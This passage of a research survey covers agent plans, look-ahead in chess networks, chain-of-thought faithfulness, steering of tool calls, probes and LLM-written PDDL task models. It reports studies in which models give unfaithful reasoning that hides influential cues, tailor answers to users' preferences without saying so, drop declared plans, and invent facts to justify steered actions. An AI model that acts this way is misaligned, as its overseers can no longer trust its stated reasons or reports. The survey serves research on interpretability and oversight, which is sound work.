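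Memorised patterns could also produce a large patching effect without look-ahead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studied a different chess network, trained only to imitate play. It made legal and often sensible moves in positions very unlike its training data, but adapted only partly to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A network that only recalled whole positions could not have made those moves, but one that had learned general patterns might. A pattern for the knight sacrifice could easily include a clear path for the rook to h4, so patching h4 would have a large effect even if the network never looked ahead. Patterns explain the results for the piece-specific heads less well, because those experiments blocked information about what a rook could do from a square it hadn't reached yet, though a sufficiently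 detailed pattern could include that too.

A better experiment would leave the board unchanged, replace the future that the network represents with another, and check whether the network switches to a first step that suits the new future. If the first step only reflects a pattern in the current position, there is no particular reason for it to fit the inserted future. The Sokoban network passed a test like this when researchers wrote a different route into its activations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed one on the carrot couplet. The largest Qwen-3 model failed on couplets, because the words it wrote before the new rhyme did little to lead up to it. Its results on "an" come from a different test, which removed or strengthened the word the model was already planning. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a planned word, the models often wrote that word but seldom wrote "a" or "an". The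 three studies of Leela damaged information about future moves or steered the network towards a style of play, but none wrote in a different continuation. They make look-ahead the most plausible explanation for Leela's play in sharp positions, but they don't rule out that the network relies on very rich patterns in the current position.

Even a network that passed could override its plan, so to explain a particular move, researchers also have to compare the move the look-ahead favours with the move the network plays. In a forgotten puzzle, "it was aiming for checkmate" may correctly describe the look-ahead, but an explanation of the quiet move has to include the preference for safety that outweighed the checkmate.

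## Does a language-model agent's stated plan cause its actions?

When a classical planner returns the plan "load, take the ring road, unload" for a van, another program carries out those actions in that order, so changing the plan changes what the van does. A language-model agent may write the same three steps before it starts, but nothing forces it to follow them. Before each tool call, the network receives the request, the plan and everything that has happened since, and it writes more text, which may not be the next step in the plan.

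If the van takes the ring road as planned, the plan may have caused it to, or the plan and the route may both come from a preference for ring roads that the network learned in training. In the second case, the van would have taken the ring road even without a plan. The two cases look the same in a single run.

### Why the text might matter

There is a good argument that language models depend on their written reasoning for hard tasks. To produce each token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and the results from one layer feed only into later layers. If a task requires a chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers, the model has to carry results forward through the tokens it writes. An agent scheduling forty deliveries, each dependent on the one before, needs to write down intermediate results and use them later.

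*PRIOR* (2026) adds a little support for the view that an agent's stated plan causes its actions. After reinforcement learning, the runs that still used tools had longer reasoning before each call in two of three training conditions. But the length of the reasoning doesn't show that its content affected the calls.

Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind model reconciliation, argues against treating the text a model generates before its answer as a record of reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that this text improves performance. But they argue that training typically rewards correct final answers without directly rewarding or penalizing the text before them, so nothing guarantees that the text is correct or means what it seems to mean. Its readability also depends partly on training.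 For example, DeepSeek gave its R1 model extra training partly to stop it mixing English and Chinese.

Kambhampati and colleagues also discuss the "aha" that R1 sometimes writes, which its developers presented as a moment of insight. They argue that the model has no internal state that could change suddenly, and that the only difference at its next step is one more token to read. This part of their case is weaker, because the activations that the network computed from the earlier text might already reflect a discovery, and the "aha" might be a report of it. Experiments could test whether this happens.

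The criticism does not cover tool calls, because a call must have a meaning outside the model. A stated plan is harder to classify because it reads like a series of calls, but no program has to execute it. Even if the plan affects what the agent does, its ordinary meaning may not be the reason. For instance, any text of similar length might have helped as much.

### Plans that agents declare and then drop

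Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked whether agents carry out their plans. They used household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). The model first wrote a plan, which the researchers then gave to a standard agent loop that chooses one action at a time. A program matched the steps of the plan to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept if every step it could check happened in the declared order, and it allowed extra actions in between. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent kept its plan:

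| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Web (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |

(The paper's text gives different figures for WebArena, between 65.6 and 69.1 per cent.)

Agents kept to long plans less often. On the household tasks, Qwen kept to 36.5 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 9.5 per cent of those with six or seven, and 1.2 per cent of those with eight to ten. Some decline is expected because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate, but the actual fall is much steeper than a constant chance of deviating at each step would produce. An agent that carried out each step with a probability of 0.8 would complete about 37 per cent of the plans in the shortest group and 13 per cent of nine-step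 plans.

The exact rates are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed its plan. On 100 household runs, the program agreed with two human annotators at 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35.

An agent following its stated plan doesn't show that the plan caused its actions, since any agent that delivers a parcel has to load it before unloading it. Dropping a plan isn't necessarily a fault, either. The van's agent was right to abandon the ring road when it learned of the closure.

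Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, agents with a plan had success rates between 2.4 percentage points lower and 4.4 points higher than agents that wrote no plan. A judge model gave DeepSeek's household plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3, yet the agent succeeded in only 48 per cent of those tasks. These figures suggest that the plans had little effect, though an agent could also change many of its actions to fit a plan and succeed just as often.

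Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforce the plan's structure. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks rose to 92 per cent with a program that carries out several plans and keeps the best result. The rate was 56 per cent with a program that carried out one fixed plan, and 84 per cent with one that divided the task into subgoals and passed them to separate workers, so enforcing a structure can help a great deal even without repeated attempts. Because these programs select each step from the plan, the plan also explains which step the agent attempts next, much as a classical plan does.

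### What the reasoning leaves out

Another way to test written reasoning is to plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and found that models' reasoning did not always reveal what had influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the design to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

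The source of a hint matters for agents because they get much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including large 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each question, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, came with a hint about the user's preferences. The hint appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. It was either explicit (a summary of the preference) or implicit (raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference).

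Judge models then read the answer and the reasoning separately. Among answers that followed the cue, the researchers measured how often the reasoning stated an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue at all. In all 15 models, the reasoning stated this intention less often when the cue was implicit, and less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B.

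Asking the models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It reduced the gap between the two channels in seven models, but in four of these mainly because the reasoning acknowledged cues in the user's message less often.

Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue. Even so, the cue may not have caused some of the answers that matched it. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half of them. Answers matched the cue in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. Some of the reasoning may therefore have omitted the cue because the cue had no influence.

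These tests show whether the reasoning mentions a factor, but not whether the reasoning itself affects the answer. A model could write a one-sided argument because of the user's politics, never mention those politics, and then base its answer on that argument.

### Changing the text

Researchers edit a model's intermediate text to test whether it affects the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the intermediate text fully determines the right answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each criterion on a list true or false and then adding up the points. If the researchers change one criterion from true to false, they know exactly what the new total should be.

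Researchers tested 12 models on four tasks, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. In a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists 70 per cent of the time on average, but they matched both the original checklist and, after it was edited, the new version only 46 per cent of the time. Comparing the verdicts with only the original checklists would therefore have overestimated how much the verdicts depended on them.

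The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the chemistry score implied by an edited list of criteria 83 per cent of the time. When it had to predict what a short program would output, it followed an edited record of the program's steps only 17 per cent of the time, although its answers had matched its own record 74 per cent of the time. This is probably because it could work out the output directly from the program, whereas the chemistry score depended on the list. Ignoring a record that contradicts the program is sensible, but it means the record didn't determine the answer. The problem largely disappeared when the models passed their text to a tool that calculated the result.

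*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect of the text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text maze where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The researchers took the model's reasoning from one situation, inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different move, and forced an immediate choice. The model gave the move that went with the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move.

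When the researchers added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, that move became its first choice in every case where the probability of the move it eventually made was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. But the model had to answer straight after the insertion, so it could not correct the mistake. The effect might be smaller on an agent that continues to reason.

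The same model usually settled on its move about halfway through the reasoning. When it announced a decision in the text, its preference had nearly always become stable earlier, typically 523 tokens before. So the model rarely makes a choice in the sentence that announces it, although the text as a whole has a large influence on the choice.

A robot's movements can depend far less on what its model writes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) studied a model that writes reasoning and then controls a simulated robot arm. Changing "grasp" to "release" in the reasoning altered the arm's approach by only 0.1 mm on average. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish affected the movements more. The text had some effect, but not the one its meaning would suggest, a possibility that Kambhampati and colleagues warn about.

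### Decisions made before the reasoning

If an agent has already chosen to call a tool before it starts to reason, the reasoning may only justify that choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the models would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.90 before the first word of reasoning, where guessing would score 0.5.

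This alone doesn't show an early decision. Some requests obviously need a tool and others come with no suitable one, so a probe may only be detecting how the request looks. The researchers therefore also intervened. They subtracted the average activations before runs without a tool call from those before runs with one, which gave a vector v, and changed the activations to

h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α pushes towards a call and a negative one pushes away from it. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

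In one case, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it can't play music. With the vector added, the model first notes in its reasoning that the tool only adjusts the volume, then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so. Someone who read this reasoning would think the model had misunderstood the tool, but the added vector caused the call. In one set of 58 induced calls that two judge models classified the same way, 53 involved invented facts, values or intentions.

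The experiment still can't show that the models decide first and reason afterwards. The researchers applied the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its reasoning, so the vector could have influenced the decision at any point. In Qwen, the vector reversed more decisions when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly (62 per cent compared with 29 per cent in one test). That suggests the vector may work partly through the reasoning text, although longer text also gave it more steps at which to affect the model.

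Other results indicate that the timing depends on the decision. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the signal for an unnecessary call was very weak at the end of the prompt, with an average precision of 0.083, but reached 0.676 by the end of the reasoning. The signal for failing to make a necessary call was already strong before the reasoning in every model. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene. In a version that answered directly, a probe could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly. In the version that reasoned first, the probe did little better than predictions based on the text's wording alone until near the end of the reasoning.

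Sometimes an agent acts without writing out any reasoning. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning switched off. It often called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in words when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb and averaged the difference in activations at one layer. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations produced a call for every "discuss" prompt in the test, and subtracting it prevented a call for every "write" prompt.

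The same vector had less effect in long customer-service sessions with many tools. Subtracting it prevented 36.7 per cent of calls, and adding it induced calls in 70 per cent of turns that would have had none. Random vectors changed at most 1.5 per cent.

Gong and colleagues can also answer the contrastive question of why the model called a tool rather than replying. The formatting instructions in the prompt make a tool call the default, and verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. This mechanism involves no stated plan, so a plan requested afterwards could only be a guess at the cause.

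### Information that the agent has but does not use

Internal evidence can mislead too, because a probe may find the right answer in a network's activations even when the network doesn't act on it. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on sparse autoencoder features of an agent's activations to detect whether the next step required a tool. The probes were right 75.3 per cent of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 71.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. When gpt-oss-20b failed to make a necessary tool call, the probe still indicated that a tool was needed in about 75 per cent of cases.

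The probe recognised 74 per cent of all steps that required a tool, whether or not the agent went on to call one. It seems to detect what the task requires rather than what the agent is about to do, so it may not warn of the agent's mistakes. Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten most important features for gpt-oss-20b, which reversed the probe's classification in 4 of 10 cases. As they point out, this tests only what the probe depends on. They didn't test whether removing the features changes the agent's tool calls.

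In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a gap between what agents represent and what they choose. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b on finding a route through a 5 × 5 grid and on shopping in a simulated online store. In the grid, the value of a move was the negative of the number of steps that would remain to the goal, based on the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 continuations. They then used linear probes to try to rank the options from the network's activations.

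In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. In the shop, the probe picked the better product while the agent chose the worse one in 40 to 44 per cent of cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shop figures imply that the probe was right 83 per cent of the time when the agent chose well and 86 per cent when it chose badly. The agent's choices had little to do with the values the probe could read.

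The researchers then tried to make the agents use this information. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the choices. A second method, Natural Value Transport, starts from pairs of options with different values, such as the same grid with one cell blocked or free. It learns a matrix B that predicts how the activations differ, Δh, from the difference in value, Δv:

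Δh ≈ BΔv.

Adding Bδv, where δv is the desired change in value, shifted the agents' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. This steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid from 14 to 30 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

The results show that changes associated with value can affect the agents' choices, but not that the agents had evaluated the options and disregarded the result. The probe that selected the better option was trained on values the researchers calculated, so the steered agent received outside information for every choice.

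The maze experiments have a similar gap. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, gpt-oss-20b chose to move into a wall, even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall blocked that direction. The researchers could also predict how decided the model was from one place in its activations. Steering there towards a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than steering with a random vector. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens worked in 20.8 per cent. The activations still matter, because edited text can only affect the next move by changing them, so the researchers had probably edited the wrong place or made the wrong change.

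### When text, action and internals disagree

Suppose the van's agent writes that it will take the ring road because it is quicker, and then takes the bridge. The stated plan can't explain that choice. If deleting the closure report from the history makes the agent take the ring road instead, the report can explain the choice, even if the agent never mentioned it.

If the agent does take the ring road, researchers can replace "the ring road is quicker" with "the bridge is quicker" in its reasoning and let it continue from there. If the agent switches to the bridge, the stated comparison was part of the cause. If it still takes the ring road, it may have relied on the travel times in the tool results, which the edit didn't change. Researchers should change those too before concluding that time didn't matter.

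A probe might show that the network represents the bridge as quicker even though the agent writes about the ring road and takes it. As with the rhymes, this would show only that the information was in the network, not that the agent knew better or that its explanation was a lie. Researchers would still have to intervene on the activations to explain the choice.

An agent's written reasoning and its internal computation can also both cause its action. An early preference for the ring road may lead the agent to write a biased comparison of the routes, which then keeps it from reconsidering. In that case, changing the preference would alter both the text and the route, and changing the text alone would alter the route. The explanation "The agent took the ring road because it had concluded that this route was quicker" would be true but would leave out why the agent reached that conclusion.

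## Can a plan be explained when no explicit model of the task exists?

Suppose a language-model agent books the 10:15 train on a website, and its user asks why it didn't book the 9:40. If the agent had an explicit model of the task, software could force the 9:40 into the plan and report the consequences. But nobody has written down what must be true before a click on "Pay" succeeds, what the click changes, or how to weigh a cheaper train against an earlier one. An agent that edits a large program also lacks an explicit task model.

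The lack of an explicit model is a serious objection to explainable planning, because all of its guarantees are relative to the task model M. A plan is valid or optimal in M, a conflict between goals holds for every plan in M, and reconciliation moves the user's beliefs towards M. Without M, these claims have no meaning. Writing an M afterwards may not help. The website runs on code that neither the agent nor the user can see, so M may be wrong about the task. The agent also never consulted M, so an explanation based on even a perfect M may give reasons that the agent didn't have.

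Defenders of planning used to have a good argument that a competent agent would need a planner, and therefore a task model. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in early tests, language models could not reliably solve standard planning problems, and failed completely when researchers replaced the meaningful names in the problems with meaningless ones.

That answer is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks, some of which needed plans of hundreds of steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best of three classical planners solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini solved 231. It still often recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure. On the other four, it solved 134 tasks with random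 names and 141 with the real ones, so familiarity can't explain most of its success. The prompts included an explicit model of each task, but the results show that an agent can plan well without a planner. Language models can often plan from an ordinary description too.

### Learning rules in the user's own terms

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) leave the agent as it is and work out only the rules that the user's question depends on. The agent can be a neural network, but the method needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the cost. The user supplies a foil and a list of concepts that seem relevant, and the researchers train a classifier to detect each concept in the simulator's states.

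In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The software looks for the answer in five steps:

1. It runs the user's alternative in the simulator until an action fails. Here, walking left kills the character.
2. It lists the concepts that are absent at that moment, such as "no skull on the left" and "on a ladder". Any of them could be the missing precondition.
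3. It takes random walks from the states in the two plans and collects nearby states in which walking left works.
4. It removes a concept from the list if walking left ever works without it. The character can walk left without being on a ladder, so that concept goes.
5. It reports a concept that remains: walking left requires that there is no skull on the left. If none remains, it reports that the user's list is insufficient.

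When the foil works but costs more than the plan, the software looks for concepts that give an action a high cost. In a version of the game where the character can also attack, it might report that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The 500 is the lowest cost found in the sample. More samples can only lower that figure, so a small sample may exaggerate how bad the foil is.

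A concept may also stay on the list just because it is common, so the software attaches a probability to each explanation. Let q be the current probability that a concept is not a precondition, and p the share of all states in which the concept is present. If the software finds the concept in another state where the action works, and the classifier is perfect, q changes to

q′ = pq / (pq + 1 − q).

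Each state in which the action succeeds and the concept is present multiplies the odds that the concept is a precondition by 1/p, where p is the proportion of all states that contain the concept. Ten such states multiply the odds by about 1,000 if the concept is present in half of all states, but 100 multiply them by only 2.7 if it is present in 99 per cent. The full version of the calculation also allows for classifier errors.

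Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four foils from Montezuma's Revenge and on modified versions of Sokoban, including one where the player has to step on a switch before pushing the box. The classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate, and the search found the correct rule every time. The lowest confidence was 0.511, for a precondition that was present in most states. Even in that case, the search had eliminated all the other candidates after about 100 samples.

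For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote the list of concepts themselves and made sure it covered the failures. The Sokoban concepts are a fairer test because they came from students who didn't know the research. But the experiments treated concepts as independent, which inflates the confidence when two of them occur together. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the switch is on. "Lamp lit" is then present in every state where pushing works, so its probability rises as though it were the precondition. If the user's list includes the lamp but not the switch, the software will attribute the failure to the lamp instead of reporting that the list is insufficient.

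In a study of the switch game, players received an explanation whenever they broke a rule. The 23 players who were told which precondition was missing took 44 seconds on average to finish. The 25 who were shown a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter to an agent, took 134 seconds. The explanations concerned the players' own mistakes, so the study shows that people learned the rule, but not that they understood an agent's choice.

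The researchers also prove that a symbolic model ranks two plans correctly if it reproduces the simulator's outcomes and costs in every state the plans visit, so the model doesn't have to be accurate elsewhere. To infer the agent's reasons from the model, they assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its simulator. A network that copies drivers who like a certain petrol station doesn't meet this assumption.

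The train website has no simulator, and the agent can't buy a hundred tickets to find out when "Pay" works. Developers could build a copy of the site or train a network to predict its responses, but such a network can be wrong about actions the agent rarely takes, as MuZero's learned model is.

### Task models written by language models

A language model can instead write a task model, usually in PDDL, from a description in ordinary language and pass it to a planner. If the task model is correct, users could then ask for hypothetical plans, conflicts between goals and the other kinds of explanation that planning research offers.

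Goals seem to be the easiest part of a task to translate into PDDL. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo and Chrpa (2026) had six language models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly, and the best translated 96 per cent correctly.

Actions are harder to model. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes preconditions and effects from short descriptions of what each action changes. Across ten standard domains, planners solved 95 per cent of the test problems using task models written by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 93 per cent using those written by GPT-5 mini. On Barman, the most complicated domain, they solved 47 and 33 per cent respectively.

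However, "solved" only means that the planner found a plan in the generated model. In the simple Movie domain, planners solved every problem even though the generated models contained only 85 per cent of the real effects. The system's check has the same weakness, because the system stops revising the model once a planner finds a plan for one sample problem. A missing precondition can't make that check fail, since removing a requirement only makes more plans possible.

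Liu and colleagues also found that the generated models contained 98 to 99 per cent of the original models' preconditions. That is impressive, but the score doesn't count preconditions that the language model invented, and a single missing precondition can be enough to spoil an explanation.

### One missing precondition

Suppose the clinic's parcel contains an oxygen cylinder, and the ring road goes through a tunnel that vans with cylinders may not enter. In a correct task model, "no cylinder in van" is true at the start, loading the parcel makes it false, and the ring road requires it:

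pre(drive by ring road) = {van at depot, no cylinder in van}

dels(load) = {parcel at depot, no cylinder in van}

Suppose a language model leaves out the tunnel rule but writes everything else correctly, so that the ring road requires only "van at depot". The planner returns the same 15-minute plan, and a validation program confirms that it works. When the dispatcher asks, "Why not the bridge?", the planner finds the 18-minute hypothetical plan, and the software reports that the bridge would take three minutes longer.

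Every step is correct in the generated model, but in the real task the van has to turn back at the tunnel, and only the bridge plan is valid. An invented precondition can instead rule out a valid plan. If the model wrongly required a permit for the bridge, the planner could prove that the van can't go that way.

The only reliable way to catch such errors is to try the plans outside the task model. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 106 problems from four domains. In its system, a language model writes the whole task model, runs a planner and revises its work. Another language-model agent checks each plan for steps that make no sense. The researchers then ran the final plans in a simulator that the system had no access to.

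In one domain, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The description omits the constraint that the robot can't take a ring from underneath another, and language models often failed to account for it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the simulator, using DeepSeek V4 Flash in every case.

| Method | All problems | Rings and pegs |
|---|---|---|
| The language model plans directly | 74.5 | 96.7 |
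| It writes a task model, without the plan check | 68.9 | 40.0 |
| It writes a task model, with the plan check | 89.6 | 93.3 |

With the plan check, the planner found plans for 104 problems, and nine of these plans failed in the simulator. One or two of these failures may have been translation errors, because a language model also translated the plans into the simulator's actions and mistranslated about 2 per cent of correct plans. Results varied a lot between language models; 31 plans failed with Gemma 4 31B.

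DeepSeek solved 29 of the 30 ring problems when it planned directly, but 12 when it wrote a task model without the plan check. It apparently left out of the task model a rule that its own plans followed. An agent that acts directly and then writes a task model to explain itself could likewise leave out what guided its actions.

The starting state and goal can be wrong too. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write them when given the correct actions. On classical tasks where software could test for equivalence, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were right 93 to 100 per cent of the time. On tasks with durations or quantities, and without worked examples in the prompt, 98 per cent of GPT-5.5's versions and 93 per cent of Opus's passed every automatic check, but only 7 and 25 per cent respectively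 matched the reference version. A mismatch isn't always an error, because there are several ways to write the same task. The researchers had no equivalence test for these tasks, and their language-model critic agreed with their own judgement in only 13 of 24 cases. For robots, perception adds further errors. In *UniDomain* (2025), which learns task models from demonstrations, 53 per cent of the failures during planning involved objects whose position or identity the robot had got wrong.

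A good test of a generated model has to check the model's plans in the real domain and check known good plans in the model, as in *SPAR* (2025). The first check can expose missing preconditions, such as the tunnel rule. The second exposes invented preconditions and missing effects. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes how to return such errors to the language model for correction. The second check alone would never reveal the missing tunnel rule, because the bridge plan works with or without it.

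### Finding the disagreement through conversation

Language models can also help when the software doesn't know what the user believes. The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* controls a robot arm on a wheelchair. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and looks for one of five explanations:

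- the robot doesn't know this kind of object;
- it knows the object but doesn't detect one now;
- it has never learned the action;
- a precondition of the action isn't met;
- there is no disagreement, and the robot can do it.

The user can then correct the robot's record. If the robot won't open a drawer because its record lists the drawer as already open, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the software changes the record. The software seems to accept such a reply without checking it, so a mistaken user could introduce an error.

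The researchers tested the system on a digital twin, a software copy of the robot, running each of 40 short scenarios three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79 per cent of the time, and gave suitable advice on recovering from a failure 78 per cent of the time. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet's IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92 per cent. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both marked them, and they mostly agreed. The researchers also tried the system on the real robot, but they asked the questions themselves, and nobody has yet shown that the system helps its intended users.

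Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, start from the assumption that the person and the robot may each know things the other doesn't. When the person objects to something, or does something the robot didn't expect, a language model works out which of them is missing which fact. The aim is to find explanations that minimise

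d(π^H(R), π^R) + d(π^R(H), π^H),

where π^R is what the robot will do, π^H(R) is what the person expects it to do, the other two terms are the same with the roles reversed, and d measures the difference. A low score shows that the two can predict each other, not that either is right. If both believe the ring road is open, they agree perfectly and the van still gets stuck.

This system is only a proposal. Moorman and colleagues describe a study in which a person and a robot, each with part of the necessary information, would prepare a dinner party, but they report no results. The study would cover missing facts but not false beliefs.

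Both robots have an explicit action model in PDDL. The language model makes up for the lack of a formal model of the user, but someone still has to supply the preconditions. Supplying them may be reasonable for a robot arm with a limited set of actions, but it doesn't help with the train website.

### When a substitute model explains the agent

A substitute model only has to be right about the change that the question concerns. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) uses a "ladder of causation" that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie devised. Its lowest rung covers what tends to occur together, the next covers what happens if we act, and the highest covers what would have happened if something had been different. "Why did I do this instead of that?" belongs on the highest rung. A substitute model that merely recommends the same train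 that the agent booked provides evidence from the lowest rung.

The user's question about the 9:40 could mean two things. If the user wants to know what would have happened on the 9:40, the substitute has to agree with the world about the result of that action. The generated model without the tunnel rule fails here. If the user wants to know what made the agent choose the 10:15, the substitute has to agree with the agent. Write A(x) for the agent's choice in situation x and S(x) for the substitute's. To explain the choice by some factor, such as the price, we need

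S(x) = A(x) and S(x′) = A(x′),

where x′ is the same situation with that factor changed.

When the agent passes its task model to a planner and follows the resulting plan, its actions automatically agree with the model. "The agent chose the ring road because its model gives the shortest time for that route" is then true even if the tunnel is missing from the model. The wheelchair robot demonstrated this directly when it couldn't grasp a green mug that was missing from its records, then offered to grasp it once the researchers had corrected them.

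When an agent acts without a task model, researchers have to test a proposed explanation by running the agent. Suppose a substitute model includes the rule that the agent books the cheapest train arriving before noon, and the agent booked the 10:15, which was £12 cheaper than the 9:40. Researchers could make the 9:40 the cheaper train on a copy of the website and run the agent several times. If it switches to the 9:40, price explains its choice, even if the substitute model is wrong about refunds and seat reservations. If it keeps booking the 10:15 because that train is at the top of the list, the £12 saving was a good reason to book it but not the agent's reason.

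## Which explanations help people judge and correct an agent?

Suppose tests on the copied website show that the agent booked the 10:15 because that train was at the top of the list. From this explanation, the user can predict that the agent will book whatever comes first tomorrow, and knows to check whether that train is any good. The user can also get a better booking by sorting the list before the agent sees it. They may still prefer the explanation "the 10:15 was £12 cheaper", which sounds like a reason a person would have, but it would not help them in these ways if the train's position decided the booking.

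Liking an explanation, predicting the agent, detecting its errors and getting a better result are four different outcomes, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. Most of the studies below measured only one or two.

### Correcting people's maps

Sreedharan and colleagues report two studies of model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's model of the task. Both used 12 maps of a building after a disaster. A robot inside knows where the rubble is, and its human partner outside has a map that may be out of date.

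In the first study, 22 participants played the robot and explained its plans by marking changes on the partner's map. Twelve only had to show the partner that the plan worked and was the best available. They mostly marked every difference between the two maps, relevant or not. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations, the smallest sets of corrections that make the plan optimal for the partner. Chakraborti and colleagues, who first reported the study, had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to, and they report that this prediction failed. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so participants had little reason to be brief.

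The study is poor evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's beliefs, because the researchers told participants to mark changes on a map. The written explanations that many participants added unprompted are more informative. Some compared the plan's cost with that of alternatives, much as Krarup and colleagues' software does.

In the second study, 27 people played the partner. They saw the robot's plan on their own map and had to decide whether it was the best possible plan or only workable. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which corrected their map, or pass. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking. They were paid more for higher scores.

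Participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because they had to work something out. After a complete explanation, though, the right answer was always "optimal", so a person could get all of these right without looking at the map. The incomplete explanations were a better test. On five of the maps (the paper also gives the number as four), these explanations showed that the plan would work but didn't rule out a better one, and people usually recognised this. "Workable" apparently counted as the right answer there, even though the plan was the robot's best. People can therefore reason correctly from a corrected map, but the study could not test whether they can tell that the robot's own map is wrong, because every plan in the study worked.

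About 40 per cent of the time, people didn't ask for an explanation even though their own map contained a better route than the robot's. According to the theory of model reconciliation, such plans should puzzle them. When the plan was already optimal on their map, they still asked for one about a third of the time.

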